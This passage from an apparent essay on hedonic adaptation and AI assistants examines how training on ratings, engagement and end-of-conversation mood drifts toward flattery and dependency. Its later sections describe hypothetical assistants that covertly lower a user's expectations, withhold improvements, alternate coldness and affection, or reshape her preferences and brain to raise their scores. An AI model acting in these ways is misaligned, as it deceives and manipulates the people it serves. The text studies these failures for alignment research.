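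Gregory thinks this can't be right, because happiness has an upper limit and goodness doesn't. If people should be happy in proportion to how good things could be, any finite good is a negligible fraction of the possible total, and nobody should ever be happy. Choosing a fixed level of goodness that deserves maximum happiness doesn't help much. If we set it at paradise, nobody alive should be more than slightly happy. If we set it at the life of a 14th-century labourer, people today should be almost completely happy all the time and barely react when things get better or worse.

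Gregory concludes that the standard has to change with what is realistic for the person. Clean water might merit 80% of maximum happiness for someone who has never had it, and 55% once it has become commonplace. Likewise, someone with arthritis should be sad about it for a while and then less sad, even though the arthritis is still bad. This resembles Rayo and Becker's point about a scale with limited range, but they were explaining why evolution might have favoured adaptation, while Gregory defends it as appropriate.

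If Gregory is right, Ada's recovered mood is poor evidence that her loss is over, because her sadness ought to fade even if the loss remains just as bad. But Gregory assumes that circumstances can be good or bad apart from how people feel about them, so his argument doesn't refute the hedonist. Arthritis is also a difficult test case because it keeps hurting, so a hedonist agrees that it remains bad. A lost sense of smell that no longer bothers the person who lost it is a better test of the two views.

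Gregory's title comes from a children's story in which a woman thinks her house is too small, fills it with animals on a wise man's advice, then takes them out and is delighted with all the room. He argues that adaptation alone doesn't make her delight unfitting, but he doesn't say whether it is fitting. An assistant therefore can't use his theory to decide whether it may take away Ada's flat and give it back to make her appreciate it.

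It also matters how someone recovers. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* describes adaptation as a set of adjustments in people's values, standards, emotional tendencies, behaviour and surroundings. After losing her sense of smell, Ada might learn to enjoy the texture and heat of food, and install a gas alarm. Or she might stop having friends to dinner and forget that she used to like it. Her mood could be the same either way, but the first recovery replaces part of what she lost, while the second also takes away her dinners with friends.

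### Neither happiness nor choice alone

Loewenstein and Ubel hold that neither felt happiness nor choice is enough to guide policy. They argue against relying on choice because people often choose badly by their own standards. In one experiment, people chose between two operations for colon cancer, each with an 80% chance of a cure without complications. With the first, the other 20% of patients died. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with one of four complications, such as a permanent colostomy. More than 90% of people preferred each complication to death, yet most chose the first operation. An assistant that simply did what Ada chose could help her make the same kind of mistake.

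The case against relying on happiness is that it leaves out much of what people care about. A wine expert may get less pleasure from an ordinary glass than a beginner does, but few experts would want to lose their ability to tell wines apart. People may also care about grief that returns only in short spikes. If Ada lost a close friend and grieved intensely for five minutes a day, the grief would take up about half a percent of her waking life and hardly change her average mood.

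Loewenstein and Ubel therefore recommend telling people as accurately as possible how an outcome would feel over time, then letting them decide by whatever standards they like. For public policy, they suggest giving the same information to a random sample of citizens, who would discuss it at length before making proposals. Ada's assistant could tell her how people without a sense of smell feel after a month and after five years, and that her headaches will probably keep bothering her, and she might still take the drug.

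This is a sensible procedure, but Ada's choice still depends on how the assistant informs her, including what it tells her first. Loewenstein and Ubel note that people choose differently when they hear about a treatment's risks before its benefits, and that vivid stories from other patients can lead people to overlook statistics.

The assistant could also use her answer in its calculation. Suppose her life is two points above neutral, and she would give up 18 of the next 120 months to keep her sense of smell, as the typical colostomy patient would for a cure. She values it at 36 happiness-months (18 × 2), more than the 24 she would lose to the headaches, so the assistant should preserve it. If she named 18 months only because she wrongly expected to be miserable for ten years, the right figure could be much closer to 10, and she would be better off with the drug.

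## Drift toward early signals: ratings, engagement and endings

Ada can tell her assistant within seconds whether she likes its latest reply, but she won't know for a year or more whether a new flat did her any good, and even then she may not be sure. If a developer trains the assistant on her reactions, nearly all of those reactions will come from before she has had time to adapt.

Developers can easily measure how a user rates a reply, whether she keeps using the assistant, and how she feels when a conversation ends. Each of these is related to her happiness, but a system that optimizes one of them can keep raising its score without improving her life.

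### Why early signals dominate training

Early signals are plentiful because users produce them during ordinary use. If a million people chat with an assistant every day and one in a hundred rates a reply, the developer gets 10,000 ratings a day. To learn how those people are doing a year later, the developer has to find them and ask. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Only 439 of them, or 37%, answered again about a year later.

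Early signals also arrive while the developer can still use them. AI companies release new models every few months, so by the time a company learned how a model had affected people over a year, it would probably have replaced that model.

Effects are also larger at the start. A reply changes how Ada feels about that reply much more than it changes how she feels about her life a year later. Suppose flattery raises the rating of a reply by 0.25 standard deviations and lowers people's life satisfaction a year later by 0.025. By the earlier formula, *n* ≈ 16/*d*², the developer needs 256 ratings of each style of reply to detect the higher ratings, but answers from 25,600 people in each group to detect the harm. If only 37% answer, it has to start with about 69,000 people in each group. The developer could therefore detect the higher ratings on the first morning without ever detecting the harm.

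Adding the later survey to the training reward wouldn't help much, because of the credit assignment problem. Ada's answer after a year hardly depends on any one of the thousands of replies she has read, so it would give training little direction, and training would continue to follow the ratings.

### Ratings reward flattery

Suppose Ada drafts an angry email to her landlord and asks the assistant for its opinion. She will probably rate the reply "clear and firm" higher than "sleep on it". By the time the landlord stops answering her calls, the developer has already used her rating. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy. Ratings encourage this because the person being flattered also gives the score.

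In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it praised almost anything users told it. Users in small tests before the release had seemed to like the update, although some expert testers thought the model's manner was slightly off. OpenAI had more user data than almost anyone, and it took the favourable early results as a reason to go ahead. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed.

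Milder flattery is harder to notice. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In one experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again, so ratings and repeat use would both favour the version that left people less willing to reconcile. The experiments measured only what people intended to do, so we don't know how many relationships suffered.

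Records of ordinary use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't their own, or acting against their own values. Severe cases were rare, at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations by Anthropic's count. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the chatbot had written for them, with one commenting "it wasn't me".

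The researchers suggest that ratings may capture what people want in the short term, or that people may really like handing decisions over, in which case the ratings are accurate. The regrets support the first explanation for the people who expressed them. It's hard to tell how common such regret is, because people who were happy with the message have little reason to come back and discuss it.

Adaptation explains only part of the problem with flattery. Ada would presumably get used to praise and enjoy it less, but a quarrel she never resolved would hurt her later even if she didn't adapt to anything. Training on ratings misses both effects because users give their ratings before either one appears.

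### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

The best evidence on how ratings change with repeated use comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to vary how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people while changing as little else as possible.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model toward some trait. Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that tried to build a relationship with one that kept its distance. They then adjusted the vector *v* until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely.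 In the experiment, the model's activations *A* became

*A* + *λ*·*v*

with *λ* set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 1 the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user, while at −1 it was cold and formal.

Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can get a model to abandon them. When simulated users asked for a change of manner partway through, models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while steered models hardly changed. In a preliminary study of 297 people, the chatbot's perceived friendliness rose steadily with *λ*, and its replies stayed nearly as coherent.

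The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, about 90% of whom stayed to the end. Each talked to a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined which version they got, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether they discussed their own emotional lives or government policy. The table compares the friendly versions (*λ* above 0) with the distant ones (*λ* below 0). Scores are out of 100 unless given in standard deviations.

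| Measure | Friendly minus distant, average | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no reliable difference | Steady |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for friendly ones |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for friendly ones |
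| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Tested only before and after |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, no reliable difference | Tested only before and after |

The friendly versions' lead in engagingness shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the distant versions rose by 0.19. People got used to the distant manner as well as the friendly one. The smaller lead was also harder to detect. With the same amount of noise, a developer would need more than seven times as many people to detect a 4-point difference as an 11-point one.

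The trial ended too soon to show whether the lead would disappear. If the lead kept shrinking by 0.36 points a session, it would be gone after about 11 more sessions, and the distant versions would be 3 points ahead by session 40. If it instead shrank by about 5% each session, the friendly versions would still be 1.4 points ahead at session 40. Either way, ratings from the first day exaggerate how much people will go on enjoying the friendly chatbot. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train on preferences from single conversations.

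The wording of the rating question made a large difference. A developer who asked only how helpful the chatbot was would have had no reason to make it friendlier, on the first day or the last. But helpfulness ratings also changed over time, falling in conversations about emotions compared with those about policy.

People rated moderately friendly versions highest, and the friendliest one put them off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that friendliness rose by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. The median 2025 model was about as friendly as the test chatbot would be at *λ* = 0.28. Training on ratings would push models in this direction, but companies may also have made them friendlier on purpose.

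A month of friendly conversation had no detectable effect on wellbeing compared with a month of distant conversation. For emotional health, plausible effects ranged from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so the study was large enough to rule out all but very small effects. But people who discussed their emotions ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

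Everyone in the main trial talked to a chatbot, so comparing the friendly and distant versions couldn't show whether both had helped or harmed people equally. The researchers therefore compared the participants with 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. A month later, participants who had discussed policy every day had slightly better emotional health than the one-time group, while those who had discussed their emotions were no different from it. But people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start. The trial also lasted only a month and tested only one model, which was much smaller than the leading ones.

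### Wanting without liking

Companies often judge a product by engagement, meaning how much people use it and whether they come back. Engagement is mainly evidence of wanting, and people can want something without liking it. Continued use still seems like a more demanding test than a rating, because people have to spend their own time.

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. They usually go together, but a longtime smoker may crave every cigarette and barely enjoy any. In milder and more common cases, such as heavy phone use, people keep doing something that does them little good and takes time from sleep, exercise or friends. If Ada adapts to a form of entertainment but still wants it as much as before, her use will stay high, and a developer who tracks only her use won't notice that she enjoys it less.

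Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt each week that their conversations were over. This sadness rose by about 2 points a week on average, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Those who had talked to the friendly versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, although people weren't significantly more likely to do so with the friendly versions than with the distant ones.

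The researchers then sorted people by whether their liking for the chatbot and their wanting, measured by sadness at parting, had risen or fallen over the month. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. For 14%, liking rose while wanting fell. For the remaining 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency.

That figure is lower than we would expect by chance. Wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would show both changes if the two were unrelated. The random assignment gives better evidence. Friendly versions produced about one more case for every 23 people than distant versions did, and about one more for every 11 when people also discussed their emotions. Even in these cases, people may have been sorry to lose the chatbot without craving it.

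Heavy use of a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean that the user benefits. MIT Media Lab researchers, working with OpenAI, found that longer daily use was associated with worse outcomes. In *Living with AI Companions*, sustained use of chatbots for companionship predicted lower wellbeing and less contact with other people a year later. Lonely or unhappy people may spend more time with chatbots, however, and the 63% who never answered the second survey may have fared differently.

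Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that how people approached AI tended to matter more than how much they used it. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, the company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March, reached 624 again in September, and matched their answers with usage records. On Claude.ai, neither minutes of use nor the number of active days had much connection with people's life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge or sense of being capable. People who used AI on purpose rather than out of habit scored higher on all four. The correlation was 0.36 for self-knowledge but only 0.17 for life satisfaction, so deliberate use accounted for about 3% of the variation in satisfaction.

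The study can't show whether deliberate use improves people's lives or people with well-ordered lives use AI more deliberately. Anthropic also wrote its own questions instead of using established scales, and it has an interest in the answer. Still, if minutes of use are only weakly connected to wellbeing, that would make heavy use less worrying, but it would also be a reason not to optimize for it. If Ada's assistant doubled the time she spends with it, the increase wouldn't show whether she was better off. Heavy use could also help some people and harm others, which an average would hide.

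An experiment can avoid the problem that people choose how much to use AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants and used software to block more than thirty such assistants. They randomly assigned each person to stop for either two weeks or only one day. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks.

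Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to the chatbot. The longer break had no significant effect on their emotional state, broader psychological wellbeing or time spent working. The effect on loneliness didn't depend on how many minutes a day people had been using AI, but it was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts.

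Two weeks later the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. But 76% of the two-week group answered the last survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The trial also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who value it more and may benefit more from it. Nobody knows whether the participants would have stayed less lonely after six months without AI or adapted to that too.

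Even so, the result counts against treating use as a sign of benefit. The participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would have looked like satisfied customers in the company's records. Two weeks without it had no detectable effect on their mood and left them a little less lonely.

### Ending on a compliment

Under the peak-end rule, a rating given at the end of a conversation depends heavily on the last minute. Suppose an assistant takes Ada through her pension forms for 40 minutes, and her mood is 3 throughout, where 5 is neutral. Finishing in 20 minutes would spare her 40 point-minutes of boredom (20 × 2). Keeping the same slow process and adding a minute of warm praise, which she feels as an 8, would give her 3 point-minutes above neutral (1 × 3).

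The shorter session would still get a 3, while the one with the compliment would get an 8, because the praise is both the most intense moment and the end. An assistant that learned from closing ratings would choose the compliment, although it does her less than a tenth as much good as finishing early. If it praised her after every session, the praise would presumably lose its effect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, talking to a friendly version left people's mood 2.5 points out of 100 higher than talking to a distant one, but this benefit shrank over the month.

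Designers should still pay some attention to endings. Among people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% of those who said goodbye to the other versions. A few kind words at the end are easy to add, and they do harm only when the system learns to offer them in place of help.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, measured how people felt at the end of a conversation and again two to three weeks later. They had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most asked for advice about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. About 75% of the advice group later reported following the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also gave the control group advice about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group reported following it.

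Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared, and wellbeing in both groups had roughly returned to its starting level. People who had followed the advice said it made them feel better, and they said so equally whether it was about a personal problem or a hobby. People who follow advice may also already be more ready to change their lives, so their greater improvement doesn't show that the advice worked.

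This looks like adaptation, but the trial can't establish that it is, because nobody was assigned to have no conversation. Without such a group, we can't tell how much of the early improvement came from talking to the chatbot and how much from taking part in a study or answering the same questions twice. We also can't tell whether people would have felt worse at the follow-up if they hadn't talked to it. Both kinds of conversation might have helped equally while something else, such as a dull month at work, lowered everyone's wellbeing.

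Even if the conversation did cause the lift, hedonic adaptation is a poor explanation for why it faded, because adaptation applies to lasting changes and the conversation took only 20 minutes. Someone who feels warm in the bath and cold an hour later hasn't adapted to the bath. Adaptation would be a better explanation if people had followed the advice, gained something lasting such as a better job, and then grown used to it. The follow-up came too soon to test this.

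An assistant trained on people's mood at the end of a conversation would learn that talking about hobbies scores better than talking about personal problems. If a user wanted to discuss her father's illness, the assistant might steer her toward her garden instead, and its training data would not show that the improvement in her mood had disappeared three weeks later.

### When ratings and retention are right

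Companies can reply that people will eventually abandon a product that does nothing for them. This is often true. Someone who asks for a piece of code can run it before rating it, and someone given a bad train booking can rate it badly on the day of the journey. According to Faisal, heavier use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was associated with slightly higher life satisfaction and a greater sense of being capable. Most of the people Anthropic surveyed also seemed to be using AI because they wanted to. 86% called it a deliberate choice and 76% felt in control of how much they used it, though 38% said they sometimes used it out of habit.

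Retention (whether people still use a product after some time) also has an advantage over a first-day rating, because it reflects later experience. If Ada renews her subscription after a year, she still thinks the assistant is worth the money after having had time to get used to it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, liking and wanting moved in the same direction for 63% of people, so continued use is some evidence of continued enjoyment.

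Retention is weaker evidence of a product's quality once a system optimizes for it. Among products not designed to keep people coming back, those that people keep using are probably better. But an assistant can keep a user by being useful, by being hard to leave or by making her sad to go, and its retention figures look the same in each case. Ratings from long-term users have a similar weakness, since the people who grew tired of the product have already left.

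An assistant that knew Ada well might do better, since it could learn which of her pleasures last, but the evidence for this is thin so far. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the chatbot a memory made no difference to how engaging people found it. When Luettgau and colleagues gave their chatbot personal information about the user, more people followed its advice (77.7%, against 73.6% without the information), and their wellbeing at the follow-up was slightly higher, though no higher than that of people who had talked about hobbies.

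Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied personalization more directly. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. The chatbot had either no personal information, summaries of the earlier conversations, or a profile based on a questionnaire. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalization did. People were randomly assigned to a version, so the comparison between versions is sound. The effect of exposure is less certain, because everyone had all five conversations and the topic changed every day. The trial focused on closeness, reliance and how much people disclosed rather than on happiness, and five days would have been too short to show whether people became happier.

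Retention is least reliable when an assistant helps people so well that they stop needing it. Suppose the assistant books Ada's evenings with friends until the group settles into meeting every Thursday without it. She opens the app less often, and the developer can't tell from its records whether she stopped needing it or gave up on it in annoyance. Similarly, two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' experiment ended, the people who had stopped for longer reported using AI less and feeling less lonely than the others. A company that measured retention would have recorded only the drop in use.

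## Drift toward changing the person

Suppose the developer stops training the assistant on ratings and use, and instead has it maximize Ada's total happiness over the next ten years. The assistant would stop giving compliments, because a compliment adds almost nothing over ten years. But in the simple model with complete adaptation, a better flat adds only about 10 happiness-months however long Ada lives in it, while a lasting change in Ada herself can add something every month. The assistant can also affect her expectations, tastes and moods, so a search for high scores will include changes to them unless someone rules them out.

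### Lowering her expectations

The easiest method is to lower expectations. If the assistant tells Ada that a restaurant is nothing special, she will probably be pleasantly surprised. Rutledge's gambling experiments support this for small sums of money. Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Barry Schwartz reported in 2006 that, among students looking for work, those who insisted on the best possible job got starting salaries about 20% higher than the others but were less satisfied. High standards may not have caused the dissatisfaction, since discontented people may also search harder.

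Understating how good things will be stops working if the assistant does it often. Once several restaurants have turned out better than described, Ada will learn to add a star to the assistant's ratings. Her expectations also guide her decisions. If an evening would be worth 6 points to her and she goes out only when she expects at least 4, a forecast of 3 keeps her at home. A clever assistant would therefore give an honest forecast until she had bought the ticket, and then a lower one. A system that talks to her all day could quite plausibly do this, and she would find it hard to detect, but each gain would be small.

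### Holding good things back

The assistant could also spread improvements out. In the simple model this barely changes the total, because Ada's happiness is proportional to the gap between her circumstances and her adaptation level. But people may get more out of small improvements than their size suggests. If Ada's happiness is the square root of the gap, moving her straight to the better flat yields about 19 happiness-months over ten years. Moving her halfway now and the rest of the way after five years yields about 26 and saves rent.

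The evidence for this is mostly about what people choose. George Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman found in 1991 that most respondents preferred wages that rose over the years to wages that fell, even when the total was the same and they could have saved the early money. In Rayo and Becker's theory, a planned rise may stop working once the person expects it, which gives the assistant a reason to keep the plan secret. Parents space out treats for their children in much the same way, and few people object. It would be much worse to hold back half of an effective pain treatment so that Ada could enjoy the rest later.

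Alternating deprivation and relief raises Ada's total happiness if she gets used to losses faster than to gains. There is also some evidence that short breaks renew pleasure. Jordi Quoidbach and Elizabeth Dunn (2013) found that people who gave up chocolate for a week enjoyed it more afterwards than people who had eaten it as usual or had been given plenty. But these people had agreed to give up something minor. For housing this seems far-fetched, because Ada would notice if the assistant kept moving her in and out of her flat. An AI companion could do it much more easily by being curt for a few days and then affectionate again. A system that learned from long conversations by trial and error could discover this tactic without anyone planning it.

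### Making her easier to please

If Ada came to prefer quiet evenings at home, the assistant would no longer have to get four busy people to the same restaurant. The assistant would be talking her out of wanting to go out, as the fox in the fable talks himself out of wanting the grapes. Stuart Russell warns in *Human Compatible* that a machine built to satisfy people's preferences may change them to make them easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, is the main formal treatment of the problem.

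The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that scores each step. The agent looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected total reward over *H* steps, where *H* is called the horizon. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person, and call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

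*M* = ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R_θ*⟩

- *S* is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of states the person can be in. Each state *θ* includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her tastes, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI system.
- *T*(*sₜ₊₁*, *θₜ₊₁* | *sₜ*, *θₜ*, *aₜ*) is the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the action.
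- *R_θ*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*) is the score that the person gives a step when she is in state *θ*.

The same step can now have several scores, because *R_θ* and *R_θ′* may score it differently. For example, if *θ* is Ada's adaptation level, the better flat scores 1 while she still compares it with the old one and 0 once she is used to it. Nothing in the model determines which score should count. When no policy is best under every state the person could reach, the paper calls the situation normatively ambiguous.

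They say a system influences someone if her *θ* develops differently from how it would have under a policy of doing nothing. An objective rewards influence if every policy that is best under it influences the person.

### A year with Ada

Suppose Ada either likes going out or likes staying in. Each month the assistant either leaves her alone, and she sees her friends, or persuades her to stay in. After a month of persuasion she likes staying in, and after a month of being left alone she likes going out.

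| Monthly score given by | Left alone | Persuaded to stay in |
|---|---|---|
| Ada when she likes going out | 6 | 2 |
| Ada when she likes staying in | 3 | 9 |

Ada starts the year liking to go out. If the assistant leaves her alone for 12 months, she scores each month 6, for a total of 72. If it persuades her every month, she scores the first month 2 and the other eleven 9, for a total of 101. But if she judged the whole year of persuasion by her January preferences, she would give it only 24.

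Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose scores they count. The table applies them to Ada's year.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ada as she is each month | Persuades her every month (101 against 72) |
| Final reward | Ada as she is at the end, judging the whole year | Persuades her every month (108 against 72) |
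| Initial reward | Ada as she is at the start | Leaves her alone (72 against 24) |
| Natural shifts reward | Ada as she would have become without the assistant | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ada as she is each month, but the assistant may not alter how she develops | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | Ada this month, ignoring later months | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Ada the designer treats as the authority | Depends on the designer |
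| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | Every possible Ada; none may do worse than if the assistant did nothing | Leaves her alone |

Five of the eight leave Ada alone, but they have problems in other cases. If she had started out liking to stay in, an assistant using the initial reward would keep her that way, and would persuade her back if she ever changed her mind. The paper calls this lock-in. The initial reward can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant using his initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one. The myopic reward fails with clickbait, which scores well at first but later makes people distrust the recommendations.

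The more cautious objectives can prevent the assistant from helping. Suppose Ada starts the year too low to want company, and the assistant can coax her into seeing friends, which she dislikes at first and then enjoys. The table of scores could be the same with the labels changed, but many people would now want the assistant to act. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two examples. In one, an AI turns a man into a conspiracy theorist, and in the other, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman into exercising. The numbers in both examples are identical, so a formula that uses only those numbers can't treat them differently.

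### Which training methods reward influence

Existing training methods have no explicit *θ*, but they still determine which version of a person does the scoring. A recommender system trained to collect clicks over a long period comes closest to the real-time reward, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Training on human feedback resembles the final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Learning a user's preferences once and then training a chatbot on them over long simulated conversations is closer to the initial reward. These matches are rough. For example, human feedback also resembles the myopic reward when raters judge replies one at a time, which limits how elaborate the influence can become.

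With the real-time reward, whether the assistant persuades Ada depends on how far ahead it plans. If it plans two months ahead, it leaves her alone, because that scores 12 and persuasion scores 11. If it plans three months ahead, persuasion scores higher, 20 to 18. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) finds a similar threshold in a worked example where an AI adviser earns approval in each round. The best strategy never cultivates the user's reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16.

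Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change only once, and permanently. The real-time reward favours the change over any sufficiently long horizon if her long-run average score after it would be higher than the best average possible without it. Adaptation makes this condition easier to meet. If Ada adapts completely to a better flat or a faster train, her best long-run average without the change is her baseline, so a change that permanently adds 0.1 points a month is enough. With 80% adaptation, the flat alone adds 0.2 points a month indefinitely, so the change would have to add more than that.

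A hedonist may ask what is wrong with persuading Ada if she really ends up happier. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding up the scores assumes a 9 from Ada before the change means the same as a 9 from her afterward. They also point out that she could exaggerate at either time. Today's Ada could block the change by rating it −1,000, and the changed Ada could answer with +10,000, with no obvious limit. This is a good argument against relying on reported scores. It is much weaker against someone who imagines measuring Ada's feelings directly with a perfect hedonimeter, though that person would have to accept the persuasion as an improvement.

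### Since 2024

Later work has mostly accepted the diagnosis and looked for something between manipulation and doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that the most cautious of the eight objectives would often lead to inaction in practice, and that AI systems can't avoid influencing people anyway. They propose letting a system pursue wellbeing within limits on how far and how fast it may shift someone's preferences. They also require the person to endorse the whole course of events when she looks back from the end. In the example, Ada now likes staying in and would endorse her year of persuasion, so this condition alone would give her little protection.

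*Moral Change or Noise* (2025) studied people whose moral judgments changed over time and concluded that an AI system should follow some of these changes and ignore others, depending on what caused them. A change after careful thought deserves more weight than one due to inattention, but the developer first has to find out which it was. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers changing values across a whole population rather than in one user.

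In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes asking people which processes of preference change they find acceptable, rather than which resulting preferences. His examples include travelling the world, taking part in a lively intellectual community, and spending time alone thinking about life. He calls such processes preference-neutral because the person doesn't expect them to push her preferences in any particular direction. He adds that neutrality isn't enough to make a process acceptable, since few people expect a blow on the head to improve their preferences.

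Persuading Ada to stay in clearly fails this test, because the assistant knows the direction of the change in advance. Coaxing her to see her friends when she is low also fails, but Russell answers some cases of that kind by arguing that someone who wishes she wanted something different often has the new preference already and needs help acting on it. If Ada says she wishes she felt like going out, coaxing her would help her do what she already wants.

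An assistant that forecasts well could weaken the test. A year abroad may be neutral as far as Ada knows, while her assistant can predict that she will come home with tastes that are easier to satisfy. It could then choose, from many experiences that look neutral to her, the one that would make her easiest to please. The test would protect her only if the assistant couldn't predict the change either, or if it told her what it predicted.

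### Raising the set point

If Ada's baseline *b* rose by one point, she would gain 120 happiness-months over ten years, twelve times what the flat gives her. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the extreme version in *Superintelligence* (2014), where a machine told to make people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The machine may understand that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is still to make people happy. People often call this wireheading.

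Bill Hibbard had faced a similar objection years earlier. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he proposed that developers train simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic motive. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and value those predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected in 2003 that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy such a machine. Hibbard replied in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that an intelligent mind would consider long-term effects and learn to associate happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction.

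In 2006 another participant on the same mailing list, Robin Lee Powell, said the machine would leave people's pleasure centres switched on. Powell cared about what people say they want, but thought the machine would act only on what makes them happy. Hibbard answered in *Two draft papers* (2006) that what people say is an important part of how they express emotions. He added that most people wouldn't recognize permanently switched-on pleasure centres as long-term life satisfaction, so the machine wouldn't either.

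Hibbard's answer works against short-lived pleasures, because a system that looks far ahead would avoid a drug that makes people happy for a week and miserable for a year. But if some treatment kept people happy for decades, looking further ahead would make it more attractive to the system. Hibbard then has to rely on the machine sharing people's idea of a satisfying life, which is a different goal from happiness.

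Electrical brain stimulation is also less promising than the thought experiments assume. James Olds and Peter Milner discovered in 1954 that rats would keep pressing a lever to stimulate parts of their own brains, and in later experiments some pressed it thousands of times an hour. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a patient who stimulated his own brain by pressing a button about 1,500 times in three hours. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have suggested that such electrodes mostly produce wanting, since there is little sign that the patients felt intense pleasure. An AI system that measured success by button presses would give the stimulation a high score anyway.

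People develop tolerance to opioids, so a given dose gives less pleasure with repeated use, and stopping makes them feel worse than they did before they started. In the simple model, the drug therefore behaves more like the flat than like a rise in *b*. Not all drugs are equally affected. Many people stay well on antidepressants for years, though these relieve an illness rather than produce euphoria.

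Genetic change might last longer. The twin studies suggest that genes matter for wellbeing, as do a few individual cases. In 2019 researchers described Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare mutation who had felt almost no pain or anxiety all her life. She also used to burn herself without noticing. One case can't show what the same mutation would do for others, and most of the genetic variation in wellbeing seems to come from many genes with tiny effects.

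### Pearce and the experience machine

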